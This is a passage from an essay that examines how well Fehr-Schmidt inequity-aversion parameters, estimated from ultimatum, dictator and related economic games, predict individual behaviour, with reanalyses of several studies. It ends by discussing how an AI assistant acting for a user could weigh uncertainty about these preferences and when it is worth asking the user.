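The leading candidate is reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. A low offer in an ultimatum game leaves the responder behind, but it is also an unkind act by the proposer. One model in Nunnari and Pozzi's collection separates the two by adding terms for intentions:

U = x − (α + l) max(y − x, 0) − (β + k) max(x − y, 0)

where l and k depend on how the other person has behaved. An ordinary ultimatum game reveals only the sum α + l. Suppose a person rejects offers below 30 percent when a proposer makes them, but only those below 10 percent when a lottery does. The sum is then 0.75 and α itself is 0.125, so reciprocity accounts for five sixths of what looked like a dislike of being behind. Bruhin and colleagues' reciprocity terms, which compare the same choice with and without a prior move, rest on similar logic.

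Reciprocity doesn't obviously explain why β is lower in strategic games. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that people are more uncomfortable being ahead when they alone determine the outcome and the other person is passive, as in a dictator game. In that situation people may feel more responsible for the outcome, or may care more about how the choice makes them look to others or to themselves.

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to keep the payoffs and the people the same and change one other thing at a time.

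| Explanation | What to change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A lottery makes the offer instead of a person | α falls |
| Rivalry | The instructions call the other person an opponent instead of a partner | α rises and β falls by the same amount |
| Responsibility | A lottery creates the chooser's lead, and the chooser can pay to reduce it | β falls |
| Image | Nobody else can find out what the person chose | β falls |

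More than one of these could be true of the same person. The last change would remove their concern about other people's opinions, but not their wish to think well of themselves.

### What proposers expect

A proposer's generous offer may come from a high β or from a fear of rejection. If the proposer thinks an offer will be accepted with probability Q, its expected utility is Q times the utility of the division.

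In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) asked proposers how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted, whereas researchers often assume that proposers know this. The study used ultimatum games over €10, played in March 2004 by 377 proposers and 335 responders from a representative Dutch internet panel. Proposers could offer 0, 1.50, 3, 4.50, 5.50, 7, 8.50 or 10 euros, but not an exact half. After making an offer, they estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight amounts.

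About half the proposers estimated how many would reject an offer instead of how many would accept it. In the fitted model, answers to the two versions of the question differ by about 22 percentage points for an offer of €3 and about 6 points for €4.50. Bellemare and colleagues assumed that the true belief lies halfway between the two answers.

The beliefs were also very inaccurate. In the model's reference group, a typical proposer expected 42 percent of people to accept €3 and 54 percent to accept €4.50, but 32 percent actually accepted €3 and 93 percent accepted €4.50. With the real rates, a selfish proposer would expect to earn €2.24 by offering €3 and €5.12 by offering €4.50, so self-interest alone explains the higher offer. With the rates these proposers believed, a selfish proposer would expect to earn €2.93 and €2.99. Self-interest then gives almost no reason to prefer the higher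 offer, and fairness has to explain more of the choice.

A separate group of 260 people played a dictator game with the same amounts, where beliefs about rejection can't matter. Bellemare and colleagues used the preferences they had estimated in the ultimatum game to predict this group's choices. The table compares those predictions with the dictators' actual choices. The predictions that assume accurate beliefs come from Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest's supplement to the paper (2008).

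| Amount given | Actual (%) | Predicted with stated beliefs (%) | Predicted assuming accurate beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7 | 7 | 67 |
| €1.50 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| €3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| €4.50 | 51 | 44 | 2 |
| €5.50 | 25 | 31 | 29 |
| €7 or more | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The model that assumed accurate beliefs fitted the ultimatum offers reasonably well overall. It failed when proposers no longer had to fear rejection, because it had attributed too much of their generosity to strategy. Fitting the choices used to make an estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

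The parameters also changed. Bellemare and colleagues modeled the harm from a gap with a linear term and a squared term. For proposers, the average linear term for α was 0.30 with stated beliefs and 0.64 with accurate ones. The figures for β were 1.31 and 3.12, although with accurate beliefs a large but imprecise squared term offsets much of the harm from big leads. With stated beliefs, the harm from being behind grew less than proportionally with the gap, which the linear formula would miss.

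The stated beliefs also have weaknesses. Proposers gave them after choosing, with no reward for accuracy, so someone who had just offered €4.50 might have justified it by saying that lower offers would fail. Beliefs may also be related to preferences, which is why Bellemare and colleagues estimated both together. They report that proposers who were optimistic about acceptance were less averse to being behind, but their table of estimates shows a strong positive correlation, so the direction of the relationship is unclear.

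Estimates also differed between the two roles, although roles were assigned at random. Responders' average α was 1.59, about five times the proposers' average. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that people adopt ideas of fairness that suit their position. The two estimates also come from choices involving different payoff gaps. Responders judged offers that would leave them up to €10 behind, while 53 percent of proposers offered €5.50, leaving themselves only €1 behind, and about 2 percent offered more.

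The responders behaved unlike typical students too. Of the 335, 145 rejected some very generous offers as well as low ones. Only 55 percent would accept the whole €10; the share was 87 percent among those under 35 and 31 percent among those over 54. Under the formula, someone who refuses €10 so that the other person won't be left with nothing has a β above 1, outside Fehr and Schmidt's limits. Blanco and colleagues discounted similar answers because hardly anyone expects such an offer. The same objection applies here, since only about 1 percent of proposers offered everything. But proposers expected more rejections of offers far above half, so the pattern was familiar to other Dutch people.

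Bellemare and colleagues conclude that young, highly educated people are among the most selfish, and that student samples understate inequality aversion in the population. Nunnari and Pozzi found no significant difference between students and others, but they had few studies of non-students. In simulations of men without jobs, young graduates and older men with little education both offered about half in the ultimatum game. As dictators, the young graduates gave much less. The young graduates' fair offers came largely from fear of rejection, while the older men's came largely from preference. An observer who saw only the offers could not have known this.

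### Framing and observation

The Fehr-Schmidt formula depends only on final payoffs, so it predicts the same choice however an experimenter describes them. Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez (2024), in *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses*, tested this in two preregistered experiments. People were more selfish when dividing losses than when dividing equivalent gains. The best explanation of their choices combined several social preferences, moral rules and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains of the same size.

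Loss aversion can make one person appear to have two different values of β. Suppose a dictator and a recipient start with nothing, and the dictator divides $10 between them. In another version, both start with $10 and the dictator divides a loss of $10, so the possible final payoffs are the same. When the dictator is ahead, giving the recipient a dollar costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2. A dictator with a β of 0.6 therefore gains 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 in utility and shares. If losing a dollar reduces utility twice as much as forgoing one, taking on a dollar of the recipient's loss changes the dictator's utility by 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and the dictator refuses. A researcher who fitted the formula to the second choice would conclude that the dictator's β was below 0.5.

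Economists have also run dictator games in which the dictator can take money from the other person. The new option leaves the utilities of the old ones unchanged, so under the logit rule it should reduce giving and keeping by the same proportion. For example, a person might give 40 percent of the time and keep everything 60 percent of the time. If they take money 30 percent of the time once they can, they should still give 28 percent of the time. If they instead give only 10 percent of the time, their earlier giving was partly a way to avoid the least generous choice allowed.

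In another variation the dictator can avoid finding out what their choice does to the other person. Suppose option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays them $5. A coin toss has already settled whether the other person gets $1 under A and $5 under B, or the reverse, and the dictator can find out for free. Someone who takes A without looking has an expected utility of

½(6 − 5β) + ½(6 − β) = 6 − 3β

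Someone who looks, and then chooses B only when A would leave the other person with $1, has an expected utility of

½ × 5 + ½(6 − β) = 5.5 − 0.5β

Looking is better if β is above 0.2, the same threshold above which a fully informed dictator would choose $5 each over $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person. Under the model, anyone who would share if they knew the consequences should therefore want to know them. No value of β fits a person who reliably shares when informed but prefers not to look. They may care more about not feeling selfish than about what the other person gets.

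Laboratory experiments have found both kinds of departure from the model. They matter because a machine that chooses privately on someone's behalf may remove the pressure that made the person share. Fehr and Charness treat self-image and social image as possible motives in their own right, and review how merit and luck affect people's choices. A person who would split a windfall equally might keep most of a sum they had worked for, even though the payoffs are the same.

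According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2009 reply, Binmore and Shaked proposed that people bring a variety of social norms into the laboratory and that the framing triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt objected that without a theory of which frame triggers which norm, this proposal can explain any result after the fact. The objection is fair, and it means that a predictive model based on norms has to specify in advance when each norm applies. But a single α and β still can't explain people's behavior when the same payoffs produce different choices.

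### Learning from other people

Parameters can also change because the person's preferences change. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others' preferences* (*eLife*) tested whether people can learn from someone else to dislike getting more than others. Its first experiment had two groups of 100 participants, who first accepted or rejected offers in ultimatum games over 100 cents. Their own share was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 cents.

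Participants then made the same kind of decision on behalf of another responder, the "teacher", and learned after each one what the teacher would have preferred. In one group, the teacher tended to reject only offers that gave the teacher less than the proposer. In the other, the teacher also tended to reject offers of 70 and 90 cents. Finally, participants decided for themselves again.

Compared with the first group, those with the second kind of teacher became more likely to reject unequal offers in their own favour, by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 points for offers of 90 cents. They also rated these offers as less fair. The groups did not differ significantly in how their responses to equal or disadvantageous offers changed, so the effect of the teacher's additional preference seems to have been specific to offers in the participant's favour.

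The study also compared seven models of how participants learned what the teacher wanted. In a simple reinforcement-learning model, they learn separately for each offer whether accepting or rejecting it works better. In the model that fitted best, they infer the teacher's α and β and revise these estimates after each answer, so a participant who sees the teacher reject 90 cents can also draw a conclusion about 70 cents. People therefore seem to do something like value learning themselves, using roughly the two parameters that economists use.

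Participants may have rejected offers that favored them because they learned that doing so was acceptable or expected, rather than because their own β had changed. Under the formula, rejecting 90 cents when the other person would get 10 requires a β above 90/80, or 1.125, and rejecting 70 cents when the other person would get 30 requires one above 70/40, or 1.75. Values this high would mean that a short session had made some people willing to destroy money simply to stop being ahead, which would be surprising.

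The editors and reviewers at *eLife* rated the evidence incomplete for a different reason. Guilt about being ahead might fade over a session anyway, and more so after watching someone who is happy to accept an advantage. The difference between the groups would then come partly from the selfish teacher's influence rather than from an egalitarian lesson. Even then, exposure to another person's preferences changed how people responded to being ahead. Researchers could test whether people's own preferences had changed by giving them a private choice weeks later that is unlike the lesson, such as one between (20, 0) and (12, 12).

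Bruhin and colleagues' finding that their types hardly changed over three months is compatible with this result. Nobody had tried to influence the students in between, so the finding doesn't show that they would have resisted teaching.

If a person's β rises from 0.2 to 0.5 halfway through a series of choices, an estimator that treats β as fixed will give a value in between and attribute much of the change to noise. A better model lets β drift from one period to the next, which gives recent choices more weight. If β drifts by a random amount each month with a standard deviation of 0.05, the accumulated drift after a year has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √12, or about 0.17, no matter how many choices went into the original estimate.

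## Testing the model on a person's other choices

A researcher who has estimated someone's α and β can test the model against the choices that produced the estimates, new choices of the same kind, or choices in a different game. The first test is the easiest to pass. Suppose a person answers the eight-choice design by tossing a coin. Of the 16 possible sets of answers to questions 1 to 4, five contain at most one switch, in the right direction, as do half the possible sets of answers to questions 5 to 7. The answer to question 8 matches the answer to question 6 half the time. About one in 13 people who answered this way would therefore fit the formula perfectly.

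Researchers could detect the coin-tosser by asking more questions of the same kind, because the fitted parameters would predict the new answers no better than chance. They can run this test without collecting more data by fitting the model to some of the answers and checking how much probability it gives to the rest. But someone could pass the test by following a rule that applies only to these menus, such as taking the equal split unless it costs more than $4. Researchers need a different game to test whether α and β describe the person more generally, which matters for a delegate that faces unfamiliar choices.

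### A search through 526 utility functions

Researchers often compare models on the choices used to fit them and subtract a penalty for complexity. Stanley and colleagues did this on an unusually broad scale. Their 73 participants were undergraduates who took part online for course credit, in groups of four to eight. In each round, one member of a pair chose between two divisions of points while the other predicted the choice. Each of the four payoffs was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁴ = 625 games. Participants had eight seconds to respond and gave about 120 responses each, counting choices and predictions.

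The 526 candidate utility functions came from switching 17 features on or off, such as curvature, an altruism term, or separate terms for being ahead and behind. Stanley and colleagues fitted every function to every participant and ranked the functions by two standard criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln L

Here L is the likelihood, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of responses. Lower scores are better. The winner has seven parameters. For option A, with x for the chooser's payoff and y for the other person's, it is

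U(A) = V(x_A − x_B)^γ₁ + W(y_A − y_B)^γ₂ − α max(y_A − x_A, 0)^γ₃ − β max(x_A − y_A, 0)^γ₃

The linear Fehr-Schmidt model came 292nd. None of the other five classic models did well either, and the best of them came 255th.

The winning function's parameters are hard to measure in one person. Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 choosers with known parameters, gave each one 60 random games, and correlated the estimates with the true values. The correlations were 0.83 for V, 0.86 for W, 0.71 for α and 0.60 for β, and for the exponents they were 0.67 on the other person's payoff, 0.39 on own payoff and 0.37 on the gaps. A correlation of 0.60 means the estimates account for about a third of the variation in the true values. That is optimistic, because the simulated choosers' parameters were spread evenly over the whole permitted range, and real people's values lie closer together. The best three-parameter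 function did much better, with an average correlation of 0.90.

The sample and setting limit what we can conclude about fairness from the results. Participants had no money at stake, met the same people repeatedly, and could look up the chance of meeting them again. They might therefore have chosen generously to earn future goodwill, or spitefully to punish someone. Stanley and colleagues accept that many people may have cooperated more than they would have with a stranger they would never meet again.

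One participant in nine had a negative weight on their own payoff, so they apparently preferred to get fewer points. Stanley and colleagues interpret this as masochism or self-sacrifice. But some of these students may have misread the screen or stopped paying attention, since they had eight seconds to answer and could win only points.

### Counting parameters for each person

Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of parameters for each participant, but the published scores behind the ranking count only one set for the whole sample. The winning model's −ln L, summed over all participants, is 2,525.57, and its published AIC is 5,065.14, which is 2 × 2,525.57 + 2 × 7. Seven parameters for each of the 73 participants would make 511. According to a footnote, they fitted choices and predictions separately, which would make 1,022.

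The difference matters because even a useless parameter improves the fit by fitting noise. In large samples, it raises 2 ln L by about one point per person on average, or about 73 points for 73 people. The published BIC's penalty for the parameter is less than 9 points, so the ranking will usually favour the function that includes it.

The table gives the best function of each size. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, give AIC values recalculated from the published likelihoods.

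| Parameters | −ln L | Published AIC | AIC with 73 sets | AIC with 146 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,274 | 6,550 | 6,694 | 6,840 |
| 2 | 2,932 | 5,868 | 6,156 | 6,448 |
| 3 | 2,764 | 5,535 | 5,967 | 6,405 |
| 4 | 2,657 | 5,323 | 5,899 | 6,483 |
| 5 | 2,628 | 5,267 | 5,987 | 6,717 |
| 6 | 2,597 | 5,207 | 6,071 | 6,947 |
| 7 | 2,526 | 5,065 | 6,073 | 7,095 |

With one set of parameters per person, the four-parameter function is best, and the seven-parameter winner does worse than the functions with three to six parameters. With separate sets for choices and predictions, the three-parameter function is best. In both cases, the functions with eight and nine parameters do worse than the seven-parameter winner.

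BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily. The published scores imply about 94 responses per person. If BIC is calculated for each person and then summed, the two- and three-parameter functions are practically tied, at 6,528 and 6,525. If choices and predictions are counted separately, the two-parameter function scores better. That function combines a person's own payoff and the other person's payoff, each raised to the same power, and has no inequality term.

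A later table in the same paper supports the recount. It gives the top-ranked function, which has seven parameters, a mean BIC of 131.7 per participant, or about 9,600 for all 73 people, while the ranking gives the same function a BIC of 5,113. The later analysis evidently includes each person's parameters in the BIC penalty.

Stanley and colleagues checked whether their ranking could find the right function in simulated data, and it could when there were enough games per person. But they mostly used data generated by the seven-parameter function that had ranked first, and a ranking that penalizes complexity too little would easily pass that test. A more demanding test would generate the data from a three-parameter function and check whether the ranking picked one with more parameters.

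### Fehr-Schmidt with curved payoffs

The three-parameter function in the table is a Fehr-Schmidt model. Its one change is to raise both payoffs to a power before comparing them. Writing X for x^γ and Y for y^γ, it is

U = X − α max(Y − X, 0) − β max(X − Y, 0)

The four-parameter function has a weight V on own payoff, a weight W on the other person's payoff, and a single weight on the gap in either direction, all applied to payoffs raised to a power. With two people, altruism and inequality terms can stand in for each other, as shown earlier. For example, V = 0.4, W = 0.1 and a gap weight of 0.5 lead to exactly the same choices as α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 in the three-parameter function. V and W count twice in the comparison because they multiply differences between the options. Doubling all three weights leaves α and β unchanged and doubles every difference in utility, which has the same effect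 as halving the noise scale τ.

The four-parameter function is therefore the three-parameter one with an adjustable amount of noise, apart from the limits on the parameters. So a Fehr-Schmidt utility with curved payoffs has the lowest AIC whether the parameters are counted once per person or separately for choices and predictions. The linear version's AIC is much higher, at about 7,505 when the parameters are counted once per person.

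The paper is also unclear about whether τ was free to vary in every candidate. If it was, an extra scale parameter should have barely improved ln L, yet it improved it by 107. According to a footnote, the model generates choices with τ fixed at 1, but a later table lists an average fitted τ of 0.97 for choosers, and the parameter counts exclude τ.

Fixing τ at 1 would have put the linear formula at a serious disadvantage. In a choice between (3, 3) and (2, 2), it would give the better option only a 73 percent chance of being chosen, whatever the values of α and β. Squaring the payoffs raises the difference in utility from 1 to 5, and the predicted chance to over 99 percent. An exponent could therefore improve the fit by making the predicted choices less noisy, even if people valued money linearly. To find out how much curvature itself improves the fit, researchers would have to refit the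 linear formula with a separate τ for each participant.

The scores of the classic models are also suspect. Charness and Rabin's model is the same function as Fehr and Schmidt's when there are only two people, but it came 268th, with a BIC 184 points better than the Fehr-Schmidt model's. The Fehr-Schmidt version allowed α and β to range from −1 to 1, while the Charness-Rabin version allowed only the part of that range where α is negative or zero and β is positive or zero. As printed, the Fehr-Schmidt version can therefore reproduce every choice pattern that the Charness-Rabin version can, so its best fit cannot be worse. Either the fitting procedure missed the best parameter values or the code differs from the printed formulas.

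### A ceiling for predictions

Even a correct model of a person won't predict every choice, so a researcher needs to know how accurate the predictions could be. One way to estimate this limit is to repeat questions. If someone gives the same answer to a repeated question 80 percent of the time, and each answer is independent, they must choose their more common answer about 89 percent of the time. Nobody could predict their answers to that question correctly more often than that.

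Repeating every question is impractical when there are 625 of them. The alternative is to train a flexible machine-learning model, such as a neural network, on many people's choices. Its inputs are the payoffs in both options and some of the person's earlier answers, and it can learn any pattern that connects these to the next choice. If the simple model and the flexible one learn from the same answers and then predict the same new ones, the flexible model's error gives an estimate of the lowest error achievable. Economists call the following ratio a model's completeness:

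completeness = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*)

where E₀ is the error of a crude baseline such as guessing at random, E is the simple model's error and E* is the flexible model's error. Suppose random guessing has an average error of 0.69, measured as minus the log of the probability given to the actual choice. If the Fehr-Schmidt model has an error of 0.45 and the neural network 0.40, the formula captures 0.24/0.29, or 83 percent, of the predictable variation. Without the network, a researcher couldn't tell whether the remaining 0.45 was mostly noise or mostly something that the formula had left out.

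If the formula predicts less accurately than the network, the researcher can look for the choices where the network does better. An advantage only on large gaps would suggest that the harm from inequality isn't linear, and an advantage on repeated questions might mean that people remember their earlier answers. But with 60 choices from each of 73 people, the network may have too little data and predict worse than a three-parameter formula, in which case its error doesn't show how accurate predictions could be.

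Stanley and colleagues calculate a related ratio, in which zero is chance and one is the score from giving each participant whichever of the 526 functions fitted them best. On this scale the linear Fehr-Schmidt model scores 0.325 and the seven-parameter winner 0.954. But they chose each person's best function using the same responses they scored it on, and they considered only formulas they had written in advance. The 0.954 therefore doesn't show that the winner captures nearly everything predictable about these people. An independent predictor, tested on new choices, could give a very different figure.

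A high score on that test would still apply only to the kind of choice in the data. A neural network trained only on two-person menus has no more information about choices that involve a third person, such as the rich game, than the formula does.

### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues designed their experiment, the source of the ultimatum and dictator lists described earlier, to test whether α and β carry over to other games. The 61 people in the analysis, none of them economists, took part at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2005. They played four games once each, in every role, with stakes of about £20, and learned nothing about other people's choices until the end. One randomly chosen game determined their payment.

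Blanco and colleagues estimated each person's α from their answers as a responder in the ultimatum game, and their β from the modified dictator game. They then used these values to predict four other decisions by the same people, including their offers as proposers in the ultimatum game. The model predicts that anyone with a β above 0.5 will offer half, while people with a lower β may offer half or less, depending on what they think responders will accept.

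In a public-good game, each of two players had £10 and could put any part of it into a common fund, which paid each player 70 pence for every pound contributed. Contributing £1 costs the contributor a net 30 pence and gives the other player 70 pence, so it changes the gap between them by £1. The contributor's utility changes by β − 0.3 if they are ahead and by −0.3 − α if they are behind. A person with a β below 0.3 should therefore never contribute. A person with a higher β may contribute if they expect the other player to do so.

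The fourth game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. If both cooperated, they got £14 each, and if both defected, they got £10 each. If only one defected, the defector got £17 and the other got £7. After a cooperative first move, cooperating is worth 14 to the second player and defecting is worth 17 − 10β, so the second player should cooperate only if β is above 0.3.

The first player has to guess what the second will do. In this group 41 of the 61 people had a β above 0.3. If they would all return cooperation and nobody else would, cooperating first has an expected utility of

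(41/61) × 14 + (20/61) × (7 − 10α)

Defecting first leads to £10 each, so a first player who knows the distribution of β should cooperate only if α is below 0.52.

The table compares these predictions with what people did. The last column shows how many people in the predicted group would have made the choice if being in that group were unrelated to making it. The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half.

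| Prediction | People predicted | People who did it | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β above 0.5: offers half | 33 | 29 | 18 | 16.2 |
| β below 0.3: contributes nothing | 20 | 17 | 7 | 5.6 |
| β below 0.3: defects after cooperation | 20 | 38 | 16 | 12.5 |
| α below 0.52: cooperates first | 30 | 21 | 10 | 10.3 |

For offers, contributions and first moves, the model's predicted totals don't differ significantly from the actual ones, but it barely predicts which people will make which choice. Only seven of the 17 people who contributed nothing were among the 20 whose β predicted they would. First players with a low α cooperated 33 percent of the time, and those with a high α 35 percent. For second moves, nearly twice as many people defected as the model predicted, but those with a low β were more likely to defect. After a cooperative first move, 80 percent of people with a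 β below 0.3 defected, compared with 54 percent of the others (p = 0.055).

With only 61 people, none of these results is very precise. The 95 percent margin of error on the two-point difference in first moves is about 24 points either way, so α could still have a moderate effect. The totals the model predicted successfully are weak evidence for the same reason, since a prediction of 30 cooperators counts as agreeing with the actual 21.

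Blanco and colleagues also estimated a single α, β and noise scale from everyone's choices together. They got 0.91 for α and 0.38 for β, close to the averages in Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, and the model fitted significantly better than a purely selfish one. But the noise scale was £13.16, so people would choose an option worth £10 more in utility only 68 percent of the time.

Part of this noise comes from the choices Blanco and colleagues included. To avoid giving the long lists too much weight, they used only the answers immediately before and after each person's switching point. Suppose half of the dictators switch to the equal division when it reaches £5 each and the other half when it reaches £15 each. The first half contribute a refusal at £4 and an acceptance at £5, and the second half a refusal at £14 and an acceptance at £15. In a model with one β for everyone, the size of the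 equal payoff then seems to make almost no difference, even though in the full lists nobody accepts £3 each and everybody accepts £16 each. Blanco and colleagues argue that dropping the other answers loses no information, which is true if each person has their own parameters but not if everyone shares them.

### Preferences, beliefs and norms

Three of the four predictions depend on what people expect others to do, so they could fail because of wrong beliefs as well as wrong preferences. If everyone knew the values of α and β in the group, nobody should have contributed to the public good, but 44 people did. The 20 people with a β below 0.3 should never contribute. Everyone else then has about a one in three chance of meeting a non-contributor, which is enough to deter another 28. That leaves 13 people with about a four in five chance of meeting one, which should deter them too.

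Assuming different beliefs can make some of the predictions fit, but not all of them at once. Eleven people with a β below 0.5 offered half in the ultimatum game, which the model can explain if they feared rejection. But as Blanco and colleagues pointed out in the 2006 version of their paper, the model then predicts 44 equal offers (these 11 plus 33 from people with a higher β), and there were only 29. The total looked right only because fewer people with a high β offered half than the model predicted.

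β helped to identify the right people only for the response to a cooperative first move, which is also the only decision in the table that does not depend on beliefs. This suggests that β measures something real about a person, but it is not much use for predicting what an individual will do. Predicting cooperation for everyone with a β above 0.3 and defection for everyone else is right for 35 of the 61 people, while predicting defection for everyone is right for 38. Knowing which side of 0.3 a person's β is on does slightly reduce the uncertainty about their choice, from 0.96 to 0.91 bits.

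Reciprocity can't explain why so many second players defected. The first player has done them a favour, so anyone who likes to repay kindness should cooperate more than their β predicts. Instead, people acted as though their β was lower than in the dictator game. Just over half of them had a β of at least 0.5 on the list, but only 23 cooperated, so the threshold that predicts the right number of cooperators is above 0.5 instead of at 0.3. A system could correct for this shift if it were known, but it could not correct in the same way for the missing link between α and first moves, because there is no relationship to adjust.

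People's choices followed a pattern across the games, but α and β mostly did not capture it. The table shows how α, β and the second player's response to cooperation each correlate with other decisions. Correlations of about 0.25 or more are significant at the 5 percent level in a group of this size.

| | Ultimatum offer | Contribution | First move | Response to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
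| Response to cooperation | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | |
| β, from the dictator list | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| α, from the ultimatum game | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.19 |

A single yes-or-no response in the prisoner's dilemma predicted the other decisions better than the 21 choices used to measure β. The first row also gives a rough idea of how well that response itself can be predicted. If these were ordinary correlations, a person's ultimatum offer alone would account for about 24 percent of the variation in how they responded to cooperation, twice as much as β. A flexible predictor with access to all their other choices should do at least as well as the offer, so β probably captures no more than half of the predictable variation.

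Twenty people behaved consistently across the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public-good game. Nine offered half in the ultimatum game, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least £5 to the public good. The other 11 did none of these things. If the four decisions were unrelated, only about eight people would have fallen into either group. Blanco and colleagues suggest that these people were following or violating a norm of cooperating and demanding cooperation in return. The Fehr-Schmidt model fits such a norm poorly. People who demand fair treatment reject low ultimatum offers, which gives them a high α, but the model predicts that people with a high α will be reluctant to cooperate first because they would hate to be exploited.

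People's expectations of others may also explain some of the correlations. People tend to think that others will act as they would themselves, which psychologists call a consensus effect. A person who rejects low offers may expect others to reject them too, and make a higher offer for that reason. Someone who would return cooperation may expect others to do the same, and so cooperate first. Blanco and colleagues report that when they measured beliefs in a later experiment, the consensus effect was the main reason first and second moves were related. A system for predicting how a user will act in a game should therefore take into account what the user expects from the other player, as well as how the user would divide money.

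Blanco and colleagues also consider Colin Camerer's idea that people feel responsible for someone whose payoff they are the last to affect. A dictator and a second player in the dilemma are both in that position, which would explain why β predicts the second player's response but not the amount offered or contributed. But the second player's response also correlates with offers and contributions, where the person deciding is not in that position, so no single motive accounts for all the correlations in the table. Blanco and colleagues expect a model fitted in one type of game to be reliable only in games where the same motives dominate, and say it is hard to know in advance which games those are.

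### Comparing choices with stated feelings

The satisfaction ratings that Beranek and colleagues collected offer another check on α and β. The same people made the ultimatum and dictator choices, so each person had a stated value of each parameter from the ratings and a revealed value from the choices. The two values were at most weakly correlated.

The ratings don't depend on beliefs about other players, which removes one source of error, but a β calculated from them can be hard to interpret. It is the effect of being ahead divided by the effect of a person's own money. Suppose an extra dollar adds 0.2 points to someone's satisfaction rating, and each dollar they are ahead of the other player subtracts 0.06. Their β is 0.06/0.2, or 0.3. If another person's rating falls by the same 0.06 but rises by only 0.02 for an extra dollar, their β is 3. That person may care intensely about equality,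 or may just find it hard to imagine how much they would enjoy money they aren't going to get.

The measures also come from different situations. The ratings were about imaginary disputes, where people may think about who deserves what, while in the lists people divided real money between strangers. A revealed α from the ultimatum game includes anger at a low offer, which a rating of the outcome may leave out. A weak correlation could therefore mean that people misreport their feelings, that their choices don't accurately reflect what they care about, or that they care about different things in the two situations.

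It could also come from noise. When two measures are both unreliable, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the things they measure:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the correlation between two separate attempts at the same measurement. If stated and revealed β have a true correlation of 0.7 but each measure has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.35. The same applies to Blanco and colleagues' results, since their subjects played each game only once. Asking everyone to repeat both the ratings and the choices after a week or two would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

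## Using fitted parameters to guide an AI system

An estimate of someone's α may be based on a few noisy answers and may apply only to the game used to produce it. An AI system that acts on the estimate has to allow for both problems.

Suppose an assistant can accept one of two deals for its user. In the first, the user and another person get $10 each. In the second, the user gets $12 and the other person gets $20. The second deal is worth 12 − 8α to the user, so the user should prefer it if α is below 0.25. The assistant's only evidence is that the user has turned down ultimatum offers of less than 30 percent, which implies an α of 0.75. It therefore calculates that the second deal is worth 6 to the user and takes the first.

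But as in the earlier lottery example, most of that 0.75 may come from reciprocity, and here nobody has treated the user badly. If α itself is only 0.125, the second deal is worth 11 to the user. By taking the first deal, the assistant costs the user $2 and the other person $10. The user loses only 1 unit of utility, because they slightly dislike being behind.

Charness and Rabin's experiments, whose results *General Social Agents* reprints, show how strongly apparent envy can depend on what the other person did first. In two of their games, responders chose between 400 each and a division that gave them 400 and the other person 750. Their own payoff was the same either way, so under the formula only someone with a positive α would refuse the other person the extra 350. The other person had to pass up a fixed division to give responders this choice. Six percent of responders refused when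 that division was 750 for the other person and nothing for the responder, and 33 percent refused when it was 550 each.

### From a single estimate to a posterior

A more careful assistant would keep a probability distribution over the user's parameters and use it as follows.

1. Start from a prior, which is the distribution of α, β and τ among people like the user.
2. After each choice the user makes, reweight the combinations of parameters by how probable each one made that choice. The result is the posterior.
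3. Average the utility of each available option over the posterior, and prefer the option with the highest average.
4. Before acting, calculate how much an answer from the user would improve the decision on average. Ask if the improvement is worth more than the trouble of answering.

The prior should come from choices like those the assistant will make, because α averages 0.63 in strategic games and only 0.12 in individual choices. The prior should also reflect how much people differ, which averages across studies don't show.

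The model used for updating matters even more. Ultimatum rejections reveal only the sum α + l, where l is the effect of reciprocity. Suppose α has a prior mean of 0.12 and l has a prior mean of 0.51, the difference between the two averages. Their priors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The user's rejections give an estimate of 0.75 for the sum, with a standard error of 0.1. The table compares an assistant that includes l in its model with one that assumes l is zero.

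| | Assumes no reciprocity | Allows for reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of α | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Probability that α is below 0.25 | one in a million | 60% |
| Expected utility of (12, 20) | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Decision | (10, 10) | (12, 20) |

Allowing for reciprocity reverses the decision, but it leaves a 40 percent chance that the user would prefer the equal deal. The decision also depends on the prior. If l had a prior mean of 0.3, the posterior mean of α would be 0.28 and the assistant would take (10, 10). More ultimatum games would hardly help, because even if the assistant knew α + l exactly, the standard deviation of α would fall only from 0.29 to 0.28.

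### When to ask

Because utility is linear in α, the assistant's choice between the two deals depends only on the posterior mean. The rest of the posterior matters when it decides whether to ask. The value of a question is

value of asking = E[expected utility of the best option after the answer] − expected utility of the best option now

Suppose the assistant asks the user to choose between the two deals. Asking would be worth about 66 cents if the answer were certain to reflect the user's preferences, and about 48 cents if the user answers according to the logit rule with τ = 1. Choosing (12, 20) would lower the posterior mean of α to about 0.02, and choosing (10, 10) would raise it to about 0.39, so the assistant would follow the user's choice in either case. For a single decision, 48 cents may not justify an interruption. If the same decision came up every week and the user's α stayed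 the same, one answer would be worth about $25 over a year.

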